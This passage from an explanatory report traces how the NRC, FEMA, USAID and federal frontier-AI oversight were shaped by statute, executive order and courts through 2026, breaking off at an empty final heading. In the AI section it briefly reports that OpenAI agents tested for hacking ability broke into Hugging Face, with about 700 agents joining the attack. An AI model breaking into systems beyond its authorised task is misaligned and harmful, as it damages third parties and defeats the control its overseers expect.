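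In a statement quoted by Utility Dive, Hanson called his dismissal "contrary to existing law", but he did not challenge it in court. After another commissioner resigned in August, the NRC had only three members, the minimum it needs to act. Morgan Lewis' *With a New Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026* (2026) reports that two new members joined in December. One of them, Ho Nieh, had been chief of staff to one of the commissioners who complained about Jaczko.

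### Trump v. Slaughter

A case about the Federal Trade Commission soon settled most of the argument Hanson could have made. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, one of its commissioners, in March 2025 without claiming that she had done anything wrong. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held that Congress may not limit the president's power to remove the agency's commissioners. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such limits.

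The ruling concerned only the Federal Trade Commission, and lawyers differ over how confidently to apply it to other agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now "likely" remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) includes the NRC among these commissions without the qualifier "likely." According to FindLaw, Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent also warned about the NRC.

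The ruling probably applies to the NRC too. The majority treated making binding rules for private parties and deciding individual cases as executive power, and the NRC does both. On the same day, the Court let Federal Reserve governors keep their protection from removal because of the distinct history of central banking, but the NRC, which dates from the 1970s, has no such history.

Jud Mathews, a law professor at Penn State, argues in *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that a nuclear accident is now more likely. He says the overstretched regulator faces unfamiliar reactor designs and a president who wants quick approvals, and has just lost its best protection against that pressure. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect. By contrast, the Kemeny Commission, which investigated the Three Mile Island accident, recommended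 that the president be able to dismiss the head of the agency at will because it thought clear responsibility would make plants safer.

But *Slaughter* provides only part of what Kemeny proposed. There is still no single administrator to hold responsible, and the five commissioners have lost their protection from dismissal. Carter's plan, which remains fully in force, gave the chair control of daily management on the understanding that the other four could outvote the chair on policy and reject the chair's candidates for top jobs. That check is now much weaker, because the president picks the chair from among the commissioners and can probably dismiss any of the others who get in the way.

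The NRC's statutory duties have not changed. It must still find "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety before it licenses a reactor, and a court can overturn a license that does not meet that standard. Since a 2024 ruling, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Mathews considers these duties the NRC's best remaining defense. But courts act slowly, and usually only after the agency has decided. Judges are also poorly placed to evaluate an engineering judgment about a new type of reactor.

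Congress can therefore still create a regulator by statute, but it probably can't protect the regulator's leaders from removal by the president, which weakens one of the main arguments for using a statute. The commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill, for example, wanted a safety director with a fixed term. Congress could still enact the term, but *Slaughter* left open how far Congress may protect officials who work under an agency head, so the president might still be able to remove the director early.

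The Congressional Research Service suggests other ways for Congress to limit a president's influence. Congress could require a minimum number of members for any decision, or a supermajority large enough that at least one member of the minority party had to agree. Either rule could slow the agency down or stop it from acting. A president could also undermine a supermajority rule by dismissing the members whose votes it was meant to require. If the supermajority was based only on sitting members, the remaining members could then act without them. If the rule required a fixed number of votes, the NRC might be unable to license a reactor or adopt a new safety rule until the president filled the seats.

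## FEMA, reorganized by every route

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinates federal help after hurricanes, floods and other disasters. Jimmy Carter created it by reorganization plan and enlarged it by executive order. Congress later moved it into the Department of Homeland Security, and a secretary of that department then removed part of its work on his own authority. FEMA's basic job has changed fairly little, so readers can use its history to compare the routes within one agency.

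| Date | Instrument | Change | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | Reorganization plan | FEMA opens as an independent agency | Congress ended its independence in 2003 |
| July 1979 | Executive order | FEMA gains disaster relief and civil defense | FEMA kept the work |
| March 2003 | Statute | FEMA joins Homeland Security | Still in force |
| October 2005 | Secretary's reorganization | FEMA loses its preparedness work | Congress reversed most of it a year later |
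| October 2006 | Statute | FEMA regains that work and some protection from the secretary | Still in force |

### Carter's plan and his executive orders

Until 1950, Congress passed a separate relief law after each major catastrophe. That year it let the president decide when to send federal aid, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Mission*. Later presidents delegated parts of disaster relief to different departments, and by the late 1970s governors were complaining that they had to deal with several federal offices over a single flood.

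Carter sent Congress Reorganization Plan No. 3 on 19 June 1978. In his *Federal Emergency Management Agency Message to the Congress Transmitting Reorganization Plan* (1978), he explained that the plan would merge five agencies only "together with changes I will make through executive action". He needed the plan to move flood insurance, which statute gave to the Secretary of Housing and Urban Development, and fire prevention, which statute gave to the Secretary of Commerce. But disaster relief and civil defense legally belonged to the president, so he could take them back from one department and delegate them to another by executive order.

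Neither house blocked the plan. Carter put it into effect with the White House's *Executive Order 12127* (1979) on 31 March 1979, which happened to be three days after the accident at Three Mile Island. He had submitted the plan 285 days earlier. Congress had only 60 days of session to object, so preparations inside the executive branch probably took up most of the 285 days. A second order in July added disaster relief and civil defense to FEMA's duties, and in December Carter gave the agency the lead in emergency planning around nuclear plants.

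FEMA stayed independent for almost 24 years. A later president could have reassigned the duties Carter had given it by executive order, but none had much reason to break up an agency that governors found convenient.

### Homeland Security and Hurricane Katrina

The Homeland Security Act ended FEMA's independence by moving it into the Department of Homeland Security on 1 March 2003. Members of both houses had debated the move the previous summer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proposed Transfer of FEMA to the Department of Homeland Security*. Critics feared that a department built to fight terrorism would neglect storms.

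In July 2005 the department's second secretary, Michael Chertoff, announced that he would move preparedness (the planning, training and grants that come before a disaster) into a new Preparedness Directorate and leave FEMA with response and recovery. He used section 872, which lets the secretary reorganize the department, and the changes took effect on 1 October.

Hurricane Katrina reached the Gulf Coast on 29 August, after Chertoff had announced his reorganization but before it took effect. The reorganization therefore can't have caused much of FEMA's failure in New Orleans, where people waited for days without enough food, water or buses. FEMA had already lost control of some preparedness grants after joining the department, and that loss may have done more harm. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, had little background in emergency management before he joined the agency. He later told senators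 that he had called the White House directly during the storm because he thought going through the department would waste time.

### What Congress wrote in 2006

President George W. Bush signed the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act on 4 October 2006, 401 days after the storm. Congressional investigators had spent much of that time on hearings and disagreed about the remedy. Leaders of the Senate homeland security committee wanted to replace FEMA with a stronger body inside the Department of Homeland Security, while leaders of the House transportation committee wanted to make it independent again. The compromise left FEMA in the department but limited what the secretary could do to it. Congress put the act into the department's annual spending bill as Title VI. A spending bill has to pass in some form, so opponents of one title can't easily stop it. The Congressional Research Service's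 *Federal Emergency Management Policy Changes After Hurricane Katrina* lists the resulting law among six responses to the storm.

The act returned many of the Preparedness Directorate's functions to FEMA, according to FEMA's *Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act*. It also included four protections meant to last:

- **Distinct entity.** The secretary must maintain FEMA as a distinct entity within the department and may not use section 872 on it.
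- **Functions.** The secretary may not "substantially or significantly reduce" FEMA's authorities, responsibilities or functions, or its capability to perform them. Only an act passed after 4 October 2006 that specifically provides otherwise can loosen this rule.
- **Qualifications.** The administrator must have proven ability and knowledge in both emergency management and homeland security, plus five years or more of experience as an executive and manager.
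- **Access to the president.** The administrator is the principal adviser on emergency management to the president as well as the secretary, and may make recommendations to Congress after informing the secretary. The president may also seat the administrator in the cabinet during a disaster.

The first two are in the U.S. Code section *Preserving the Federal Emergency Management Agency* and were still in force in mid-2026. They bar a secretary from repeating what Chertoff did. Bush objected to the qualifications rule in his signing statement, arguing that it excluded many of the people best suited to the job and intruded on the president's power of appointment.

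### A council with no power to reorganize

Donald Trump tested these protections much harder than any earlier president. Four days into his second term, in January 2025, he talked of "getting rid of" FEMA, and he created a FEMA Review Council by executive order. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth co-chaired the 12-member council. The Independent's *Trump proposed getting rid of FEMA, but his review council seems focused* describes the other members as mostly from Republican states.

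A draft of the council's report in December 2025 proposed cutting FEMA's workforce by half and renaming the agency, according to CNN's *Trump’s FEMA council to recommend dramatic downsizing and overhaul* (2025). In its final report, in May 2026, the council dropped the 50 percent cut and recommended a strategic review of staffing. The report came 15 months after Trump created the council by executive order, so the order took about as long to produce advice as Congress had taken to produce a statute in 2006.

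The report also recommended raising the damage threshold for federal aid by more than half. WSKG's *A Trump council recommends overhauling FEMA. Here are 3 key changes* (2026) gives the council's estimate that 29 percent of the disasters declared from 2012 to 2025 would not have met the higher threshold. Many of the proposals need Congress, but a president could carry out much of this one alone, because the president decides which disasters to declare. The restrictions Congress passed in 2006 apply to the secretary, not the president. The higher threshold could reduce the number of places FEMA helps even if the agency kept all its offices.

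### What the Supreme Court allowed in July 2025

Trump moved to cut staff without the council. In February 2025 he signed Executive Order 14210, which told agencies to prepare for large-scale layoffs. The American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), other unions, nonprofits and local governments sued, and in May Judge Susan Illston of the federal district court in San Francisco blocked layoffs and reorganizations at about twenty agencies. She thought a president probably needed Congress's cooperation for changes that large. The administration appealed at once and went to the Supreme Court (Just Security, *Federal court halts mass layoffs civil service*).

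On 8 July 2025, in *Trump v. AFGE*, the Supreme Court suspended Illston's injunction while the lawsuit continued. The Court thought the administration would probably succeed in showing that the executive order was lawful, but it took no view on the legality of any agency's plan. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who agreed with the result, pointed out that the order required agencies to act consistently with applicable law and that the plans were not before the Court. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, would have left the injunction in place because the cuts could be hard to reverse by the time a court ruled on them.

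Six days later, in *McMahon v. New York*, the Court let the Department of Education go ahead with dismissing nearly 1,400 employees, part of cuts that roughly halved its staff. A judge in Boston had ordered the department to take them back, finding that it could no longer carry out duties Congress had assigned it. The administration agreed that only Congress could abolish the department, but called the dismissals streamlining and argued that civil service boards should hear the employees' complaints. The majority gave no reasons. Sotomayor, joined by Jackson and Justice Elena Kagan, argued in dissent that a president may not abolish a department by firing the people who do its work.

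Both orders were interim, so neither settled how far an administration can cut a statutory agency before the cuts amount to repealing the statute. Under them, employees lose their jobs while the case proceeds, and many will have found other work by the time a court decides that the agency should have kept them.

Challengers have done better when a spending law contains a specific prohibition. The act that ended the government shutdown in November 2025 paused further layoffs until 30 January 2026. That December, Judge Illston relied on it to reverse at least 500 dismissals at five agencies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Shutdown Layoffs Paused Again by California Judge* (2025). In October 2026 the same federal court stopped the Agriculture Department from spending money on its reorganization. Common Dreams' *Federal Court Blocks 'Blatantly Illegal' Trump Effort to Restructure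 USDA* quotes AFGE's president as saying that Congress had plainly told the department not to close offices and move staff without permission. But these protections last only as long as the spending law, which in the Agriculture Department's case had about two months left.

### The staffing case

The unions brought FEMA into the same lawsuit in January 2026, which gave Illston a chance to rule on an actual plan. In December 2025, the Department of Homeland Security had told FEMA's leaders to submit a staffing plan with a 50 percent cut. At the start of January, FEMA stopped renewing the contracts of some of its on-call disaster workers, known as CORE employees. FEMA has about 10,000 CORE employees, whose two- to four-year terms it had routinely renewed, according to the Associated Press (2026).

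At first Illston leaned against the unions. Roll Call's *Judge hears arguments over potential FEMA job cuts* (2026) reported that on 3 March she saw too little evidence that the department had ordered the cuts. Who ordered them mattered because Congress had restricted the secretary, and the government could have presented the same cuts as FEMA's own decision. She then turned to expedited discovery, in which the parties exchange evidence on a short timetable.

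On 11 September 2026 Judge Illston ruled that the plan to halve FEMA's staff was unlawful. She found that senior Homeland Security officials had directed it over the objections of FEMA's own supervisors, and that the 50% figure looked as if someone had "pulled [it] from thin air". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal judge rules Trump administration plan for 50% FEMA staffing cuts was unlawful* (2026), she read the 2006 act as leaving staffing levels to FEMA and barring the department from substantially reducing FEMA's functions. The trial court, at least, therefore enforced the functions clause. Illston ordered no specific remedy and told the two sides to work one out.

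The ruling came more than eight months after the contracts began to lapse. FEMA had already paused the non-renewals in late January, just before a severe winter storm, and in May the government told the court that it had offered to reappoint every affected worker. By then, Markwayne Mullin had replaced Noem as secretary. The lawsuit, the storm and the change of secretary may all have contributed to the reversal.

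The clause did much less to prevent other departures. GAO, Congress's auditor, counted more than 4,300 departures in fiscal 2025, about 17 percent of the workforce. More than 1,500 of those people left through voluntary programs. FEMA hired about 2,900 people in the same period, so the net loss was about 1,400, though GAO warned that FEMA had lost experienced staff. Another 2,500 people left in fiscal 2026 through May. A secretary who pays people to resign has arguably reduced FEMA's capability, but the act sets no minimum staffing level against which a judge could measure the reduction.

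The act leaves another gap, which is still open. It restricts the secretary, so FEMA's administrator may have more freedom than the secretary to shrink the agency. In a memo of 6 October 2026, senior FEMA officials proposed to the administrator, Cameron Hamilton, that the agency gradually close several resilience offices and merge others, according to UA.News' *Trump administration considers reducing FEMA centralization*. Illston's reading of the act might help Hamilton if he adopted the proposal on his own initiative, but the functions clause would probably apply if the unions could show that Mullin's office had ordered it.

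David Richardson, who led FEMA for part of 2025, argues in *Last Chance* (2026) that headquarters needs no more than 1,000 of its roughly 6,000 employees to perform the "seven or eight" essential tasks that the law requires. He expects the current plan to fail because political appointees fear headlines about an unprepared agency and because states depend on the money. Richardson has a reason to stress other people's timidity, since the department rejected his own plan, but his account fits the retreat on staffing. He told Hersher (2026), for *Inside the failed mission to eliminate FEMA*, that the administration had given up on eliminating the agency.

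### Administrators who were not administrators

FEMA had no confirmed administrator for the first 18 months of Trump's second term. Four people led it in turn as the "senior official performing the duties of the administrator". Udvardy (2026), in *Senate Confirms Unqualified Cameron Hamilton to Lead FEMA*, calls all four unqualified. The qualifications clause covers the person the president appoints as administrator, but it may not cover someone who only performs the duties.

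States suing over cancelled grants claimed that Hamilton and Richardson had held the job unlawfully. Bloomberg Government's *FEMA's Gutting of Disaster Mitigation Program Ruled Unlawful* reports that the judge declined to decide because both had already left. Short tenures can therefore protect this kind of appointment from review, since the person may leave before a court reaches the question.

The administration had fired Hamilton on 8 May 2025, the day after he told a House panel that eliminating FEMA would not be in the public's best interest, though he had written a memo titled "Abolishing FEMA" two months earlier. Trump nominated him for the permanent job a year after firing him. The Senate confirmed him on 7 August 2026 in a single 51–47 vote on 74 nominees, as Sobhani, Patton and Mertyris (2026) reported in *Senate Confirms Cameron Hamilton as FEMA Administrator*.

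Whether Hamilton meets the legal standard depends on how loosely one reads it. Udvardy, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, considers him the first administrator since 2006 to fall short. He had never run a state or local emergency agency. Hamilton (2026) told senators that he had nearly twenty years of experience in "executive leadership, public service, response and recovery operations" and other work. The act does not require the five years of executive experience to be in emergency management, so a willing senator could accept this background. In practice, only the Senate can enforce the standard, and the Butler Eagle (2026) reported that no senator questioned his suitability at his June hearing.

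The promise of access to the president did little for FEMA either. The act gives FEMA's head a right to advise Congress, but that right is worth much less because nothing in the act stops the president from dismissing the official the next day. In 2025 Noem also required her personal approval for FEMA spending above $100,000. After floods in Texas that July killed at least 138 people, the administration's spending restrictions delayed search-and-rescue teams by more than 72 hours, according to Common Dreams. Brown had bypassed the department by telephone in 2005, but that would be harder for an official who has no job security and needs the secretary's approval for large expenses.

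### Grants that Congress had paid for

Judges were more willing to protect specific programs than the agency's independence. In April 2025 FEMA ended Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC), a program that paid for work such as flood barriers before disasters. That December, a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that ending the program was unlawful. FEMA reinstated it on 25 March 2026 after further court orders, though Udvardy notes that projects FEMA had selected but not yet funded were still waiting in August.

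Another judge ruled in May 2026 against the closure of a program that reimbursed groups helping migrants released from federal custody. The department had said the program no longer served its priorities, which the judge found conflicted with Congress's purpose in appropriating the money (Bloomberg Government, *FEMA Violated Law When It Ended Migrant Aid Grants, Judge Rules*, 2026). A federal court in Rhode Island also barred the administration from requiring states to help with immigration enforcement to receive emergency funds. States had to return to that court twice to have the order enforced, most recently in November 2026 (Woolston, *States Win 2nd Bid To Block New FEMA Immigration Terms*, 2026).

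States are also better placed to sue than a weakened agency is, because a state that loses a grant can show a judge exactly how much it lost. An agency cannot sue its own department, and flood plain residents would struggle to prove that a vacant post at FEMA will harm them.

### Out of the department again?

The distinct-entity clause has held in that FEMA remains a separate agency with its own name and administrator. But Congress required it to be a distinct entity *within the Department*, so a president could not make it independent by executive order. Carter made FEMA independent with a reorganization plan, but that route has been closed since 1984.

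Several council members and most of the public comments favored independence, but Noem opposed it and the council's draft kept FEMA in her department. In July 2025 Representatives Sam Graves, a Republican, and Rick Larsen, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make FEMA an independent, cabinet-level agency reporting to the president. The House transportation committee approved it 57 to 3 that September. Congress was still considering a bipartisan FEMA bill, apparently this one, when the council reported in May 2026. Michael Coen, a former FEMA chief of staff, thought Congress could use it to enact some of the council's ideas.

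Independence would free FEMA from a secretary like Noem, but it would not stop a president who wanted a smaller agency. The 2006 clause that Illston enforced restricts the secretary, so unless Congress rewrote it to cover the president or the administrator, an independent FEMA could have less protection in court than it has now.

### USAID, a statute without an agency

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) shows how far an agency can be reduced without repealing the statute behind it. John F. Kennedy established it in 1961 by executive order, using powers over foreign aid that Congress had given to the president. A later president could have closed it the same way until 1998, when Congress wrote it into statute as an establishment within the executive branch. The same act gave the president one chance to abolish USAID through a reorganization plan, but Bill Clinton kept it.

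Trump froze most foreign aid on 20 January 2025. USAID had about 10,000 people worldwide, and within weeks officials had put most of its staff on leave and closed its headquarters to them. Annual spending law required the administration to consult Congress before reorganizing the agency, but Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote to lawmakers about a possible reorganization after the dismantling had begun. In March he announced that the administration had cancelled 83 percent of USAID's programs and would move the rest to the State Department. USAID stopped running foreign aid on 1 July, although the section of the U.S. Code that establishes it was still in force.

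In March a federal judge in Maryland found that the shutdown probably violated the Constitution and ordered the administration to restore some employees' access. An appeals court suspended his order ten days later. In July Congress cancelled about $8 billion in foreign aid at Trump's request. That made it harder to argue that he was defying Congress on spending, although lawmakers had not voted to abolish the agency.

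By the three measures of durability, USAID's legal existence outlasted its staff and budget, and the State Department continued a much smaller version of its work. The 1998 act required USAID to exist but had no counterpart to FEMA's functions clause, so FEMA's defenders had a better case. That difference probably mattered less than whom each agency served. Governors of both parties ask for FEMA's help, usually in public and often just before an election, while most of the people who relied on USAID lived abroad and could not vote. Speed also mattered, because officials emptied USAID in weeks, before any court could rule on the whole plan, whereas FEMA's largest cuts were due to take months and a winter storm came before they were finished.

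## Federal authority over frontier AI built by executive action, 2023 to 2026

FEMA's defenders could invoke a statute in court, but federal oversight of frontier AI has no such protection, because Congress has never named a regulator for it or required companies to get a license before releasing a model. Two presidents have instead built that oversight from executive orders, powers in older statutes, and voluntary agreements with the companies. The earliest part, from 2023, has already gone through a change of administration.

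### Biden's order and the institute that outlived it

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it assigned tasks to federal agencies, but one section imposed requirements on AI developers. Biden based that section on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president require companies to supply information about industries important to national defense. He told the Commerce Department to apply the law to any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was probably more than any company had used at that point. Those companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and their safety test results.

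Biden was delegating a power Congress had already given the president. Critics objected that Congress had written the act to keep military suppliers producing, and that it was a poor basis for supervising commercial software. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but had not finished it when Biden left office.

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and 448 days after Biden signed it. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told officials to review agencies' actions under Biden's order and to suspend or change any that conflicted with his own policy. The reporting duty lapsed. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order Trump issued that December, called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry". It also directed Justice Department lawyers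 to challenge state AI laws, since a president can't cancel a state law by executive order.

The AI Safety Institute survived all this. Gina Raimondo, Biden's Secretary of Commerce, had set it up in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement laboratory. Its staff tested advanced models for dangerous abilities, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let them examine new models before and after release. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's Secretary of Commerce, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He kept the testing but focused it on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He also gave it new work, including evaluating Chinese models and opposing foreign regulation he considered burdensome to American companies.

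The law partly explains why the institute survived. Biden's order gave tasks to the Secretary of Commerce and to NIST but did not create the institute, so revoking the order did not abolish it. NIST's work on AI also had a statutory basis that Trump could not revoke. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 added section 278h–1 to title 15 of the U.S. Code, according to notes to the Code on CounselStack, a legal database. The section directs NIST to develop standards and guidance for AI. Raimondo and Lutnick both used a secretary's ordinary freedom to arrange work that Congress had assigned to the department, much as James Watt had done when he created the Minerals Management Service.

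Politics probably mattered as much. The institute could not fine a developer or block a release, so companies had little reason to want it abolished. They got free testing by people who could draw on classified information about threats, and the new administration got experts who could tell it what Chinese models could do. The reporting duty had fewer supporters because it required work from companies and gave them nothing in return.

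CAISI still has no statute establishing it, though some members of Congress want to pass one, and a future secretary of commerce could close it by order. Its survival also did not guarantee it the most important new work. When Trump gave the government a role in reviewing frontier models in June 2026, he put the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of deciding which models to cover. His order does not mention CAISI, and it includes the director of NIST only as the official through whom Commerce is to be consulted.

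### Executive Order 14409 and voluntary review

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order cites the Constitution and the laws in general as its authority, but no particular statute.

Much of the order concerns the defense of computer systems. Trump gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 30 days to issue binding directives to civilian agencies on protecting their networks, using a power that Congress had given the Department of Homeland Security years earlier. He told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, which companies could choose to join, where the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could find software flaws and coordinate repairs. He provided no new money in the order but told the budget office to look for existing grant programs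 with funds available for developers of AI tools that detect such flaws.

Under Section 3, which covers frontier models, the NSA and other agencies develop a classified test of how well a model can hack, and the NSA's director decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. An electricity company, for example, might use the model to find weaknesses in its own network before criminals could use it to find them. Because the test covers only hacking, a model that hacked poorly but was very good at helping someone design a pathogen would fall outside the framework.

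Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Trump gave up very little by adding this clause, since he could not have created a general licensing system by executive order. It probably matters more as an instruction to officials not to treat the framework as compulsory. But it covers only section 3, so it does not limit agencies' powers under other laws.

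Trump also told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The main federal hacking law generally requires prosecutors to show that someone acted knowingly or intentionally, so it applies much more clearly to a criminal who directs an AI agent to attack a bank than to a company whose agents attack a target nobody chose.

### Commerce's directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

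On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a power outside section 3 to issue an export-control directive against two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lifted the directive on 30 June.

Commerce's power over exports comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A company that exports a controlled product without the required license can face heavy fines, and its employees can go to prison. Commerce can tell a single company that a particular product now needs a license without first publishing a rule, as the government did with Nvidia's AI chips in 2022 and again in 2025. The act also exempts these decisions from the usual public comment requirements and from the ordinary route for challenging an agency in court. Export control is therefore about as fast as a secretarial order, but unlike such an order, it can be directed at a private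 company.

It is debatable whether the act suits AI models. It covers goods, software and technology that leave the country, and technology or source code released to a foreign national inside it. A model fits that description fairly well if someone copies its weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how it behaves, onto a server abroad. Commerce took this view in January 2025, when it issued a rule controlling the weights of the most advanced closed models. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

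The act fits much less well when a customer abroad queries a model running in an American data center, because the customer receives an answer while the weights stay in the data center. Commerce had advised companies for years that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not in itself an export of that software. In 2024 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if the existing act clearly covered such access.

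The government's best reply is probably that a model's answers can contain controlled technology. The Commerce Department already restricts exports of some tools for breaking into computers, and a model that writes such tools on request could supply them to anyone with an account. That argument is stronger for restricting foreign users than American ones. But a developer that can't reliably tell the two apart might have to cut off everyone, and the export control would then work much like a ban on releasing the model at home.

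The directive lasted 18 days, too short a time for the courts to settle whether Commerce has this power. Commerce can therefore still claim it, and developers can't be sure how a judge would rule.

### The unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409 gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary review framework. In *The Many Open Questions*, published on the national security law site Lawfare, Conner (2026) reported that the administration had not publicly released the framework by 13 October. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who was allowed to see it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In his title, Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

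A developer can legally decline the review and release its model, and the order gives officials no power to punish it. But a developer that considered declining in August would have remembered what Commerce did in June. It might also have wanted federal contracts, or the NSA's help finding weaknesses in its security. If every leading developer submits its models and waits for officials to be satisfied, the review is close to licensing in practice, though not in law.

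It would also lack some of the protections that come with a real license. Congress usually sets the standard an applicant must meet, and a rejected applicant can normally ask for reasons and go to court. Under section 5, Trump's order gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government. A company that submitted a model, waited 30 days and then got a discouraging phone call would have no formal decision to appeal.

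While the framework is secret, it is hard to judge how much pressure developers feel. The administration has a good reason to keep the test itself classified, because a list of the attacks that worry the NSA would help attackers. But the government could publish the procedure, including who reviews a model, how long the review takes and what happens afterwards, without revealing the test questions.

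### The Accord and a new name for AI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

On 29 September Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* lists them as Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, also includes the heads of Amazon and Microsoft. The shorter list is probably right, because the administration met with only six companies in December to discuss carrying out the Accord.

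Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry during training and use, and to prevent them from breaking into other systems in unintended ways. An internal team would check that these controls worked, and an outside auditor or evaluator would assess them independently. A committee of the company's board would receive the findings and ensure that any problems were fixed. The Accord covers more kinds of danger than the June order, and the unintended hacking it describes closely resembles what happened at Hugging Face.

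The Accord was voluntary and seems to have no legal force of its own, as El Cronista notes. The companies' promises could still have legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against businesses that deceive consumers. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had approved its safety controls when no auditor had, the FTC might treat the claim as deceptive. It generally could not fine the company for a first offense, and its case would be much weaker if the company withdrew from the Accord and said so.

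The Accord also leaves the quality of an audit mostly up to the companies. RedState's writer, who reports 30 years of work in regulated industries, supported Trump's general approach but noted that the document contains no standards for auditors to apply. A professional auditor's commentary for Federal News Network, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), calls for rules covering the auditors themselves, partly because careful firms otherwise risk losing business to firms that do the work badly. Developers would be under commercial pressure to choose a cheap, lenient auditor over a demanding one.

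After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created a board in 2002 with legal power to inspect and discipline the auditors of public companies. An accord can't create such a board. It also can't exempt its signatories from antitrust law, which could become a problem if competing companies used their meetings to agree to delay new models.

On the day of the Accord, Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, websites and reports, as far as the law permits. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, which reprints the order in full, describes the change as an attempt to improve public opinion of the technology and cites a Quinnipiac University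 poll in which 71 percent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI.

The order gave the new term the same definition that Congress wrote for "artificial intelligence". Trump could not change a statute's wording, so he gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition for Congress to enact. The order did not change the powers of any agency or company.

### Who created the Super Intelligence Force?

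On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on Truth Social and named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) lists three other senior members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, who runs technology at the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its job is to coordinate federal work on AI and deal with outside groups, from AI companies to religious organizations.

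No executive order creating the Force is publicly known, and Trump's order of 29 September does not mention it. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the members adopted a charter at their first meeting on 15 October. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports a White House statement from that evening, which said that the task force had formally established the group for 120 days. By that account, the Force completed its own creation. Trump may have signed an unpublished memorandum, but a president does not need a formal order to tell his officials to meet.

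A formal order would matter if Trump wanted the Force to use his statutory powers, because a Truth Social post does not meet the legal requirements for delegating them. The Force therefore appears to have less formal authority than Tom Ridge's Office of Homeland Security, which was created by executive order.

The Force doesn't appear to have a budget either. It probably relies on staff and money from its members' agencies, which is workable for 120 days. But under a 1944 law, an agency that has existed for more than a year generally can't spend federal money without specific approval from Congress. If the Force lasts that long and the law applies to it, Trump would have to ask for an appropriation or close it.

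The Force's members have legal powers that the Force lacks. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing involving AI. The FTC can investigate companies and demand documents, and Ferguson leads the FTC and the Force's law enforcement committee. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, Trump can dismiss Ferguson at will, which makes it easier to push for an investigation through the Force. But the FTC would still have to find a violation of a law passed by Congress.

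Clayton's own office adds little here, because its powers over the intelligence agencies do not extend to private developers.

At the first meeting the members also gave Michael a committee on reporting and response, and Kupor one on critical infrastructure. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, took charge of carrying out the Accord. The members commissioned a study of AI's risks from the president's science advisers. They also planned a system for developers to warn the government about "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". (A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safety restrictions.)

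Such warnings would be useful, but the Force can't require them. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter calls for examining whether developers should have a legal duty to notify the government. Congress would probably have to create that duty. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the members discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting. A bill would also need support in the Senate, where several influential Republicans had not known about the Force before Trump announced it, according to Politico reporting cited in UA.News' *Trump announces US Super Intelligence Force*.

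### The dates agreed on 3 December

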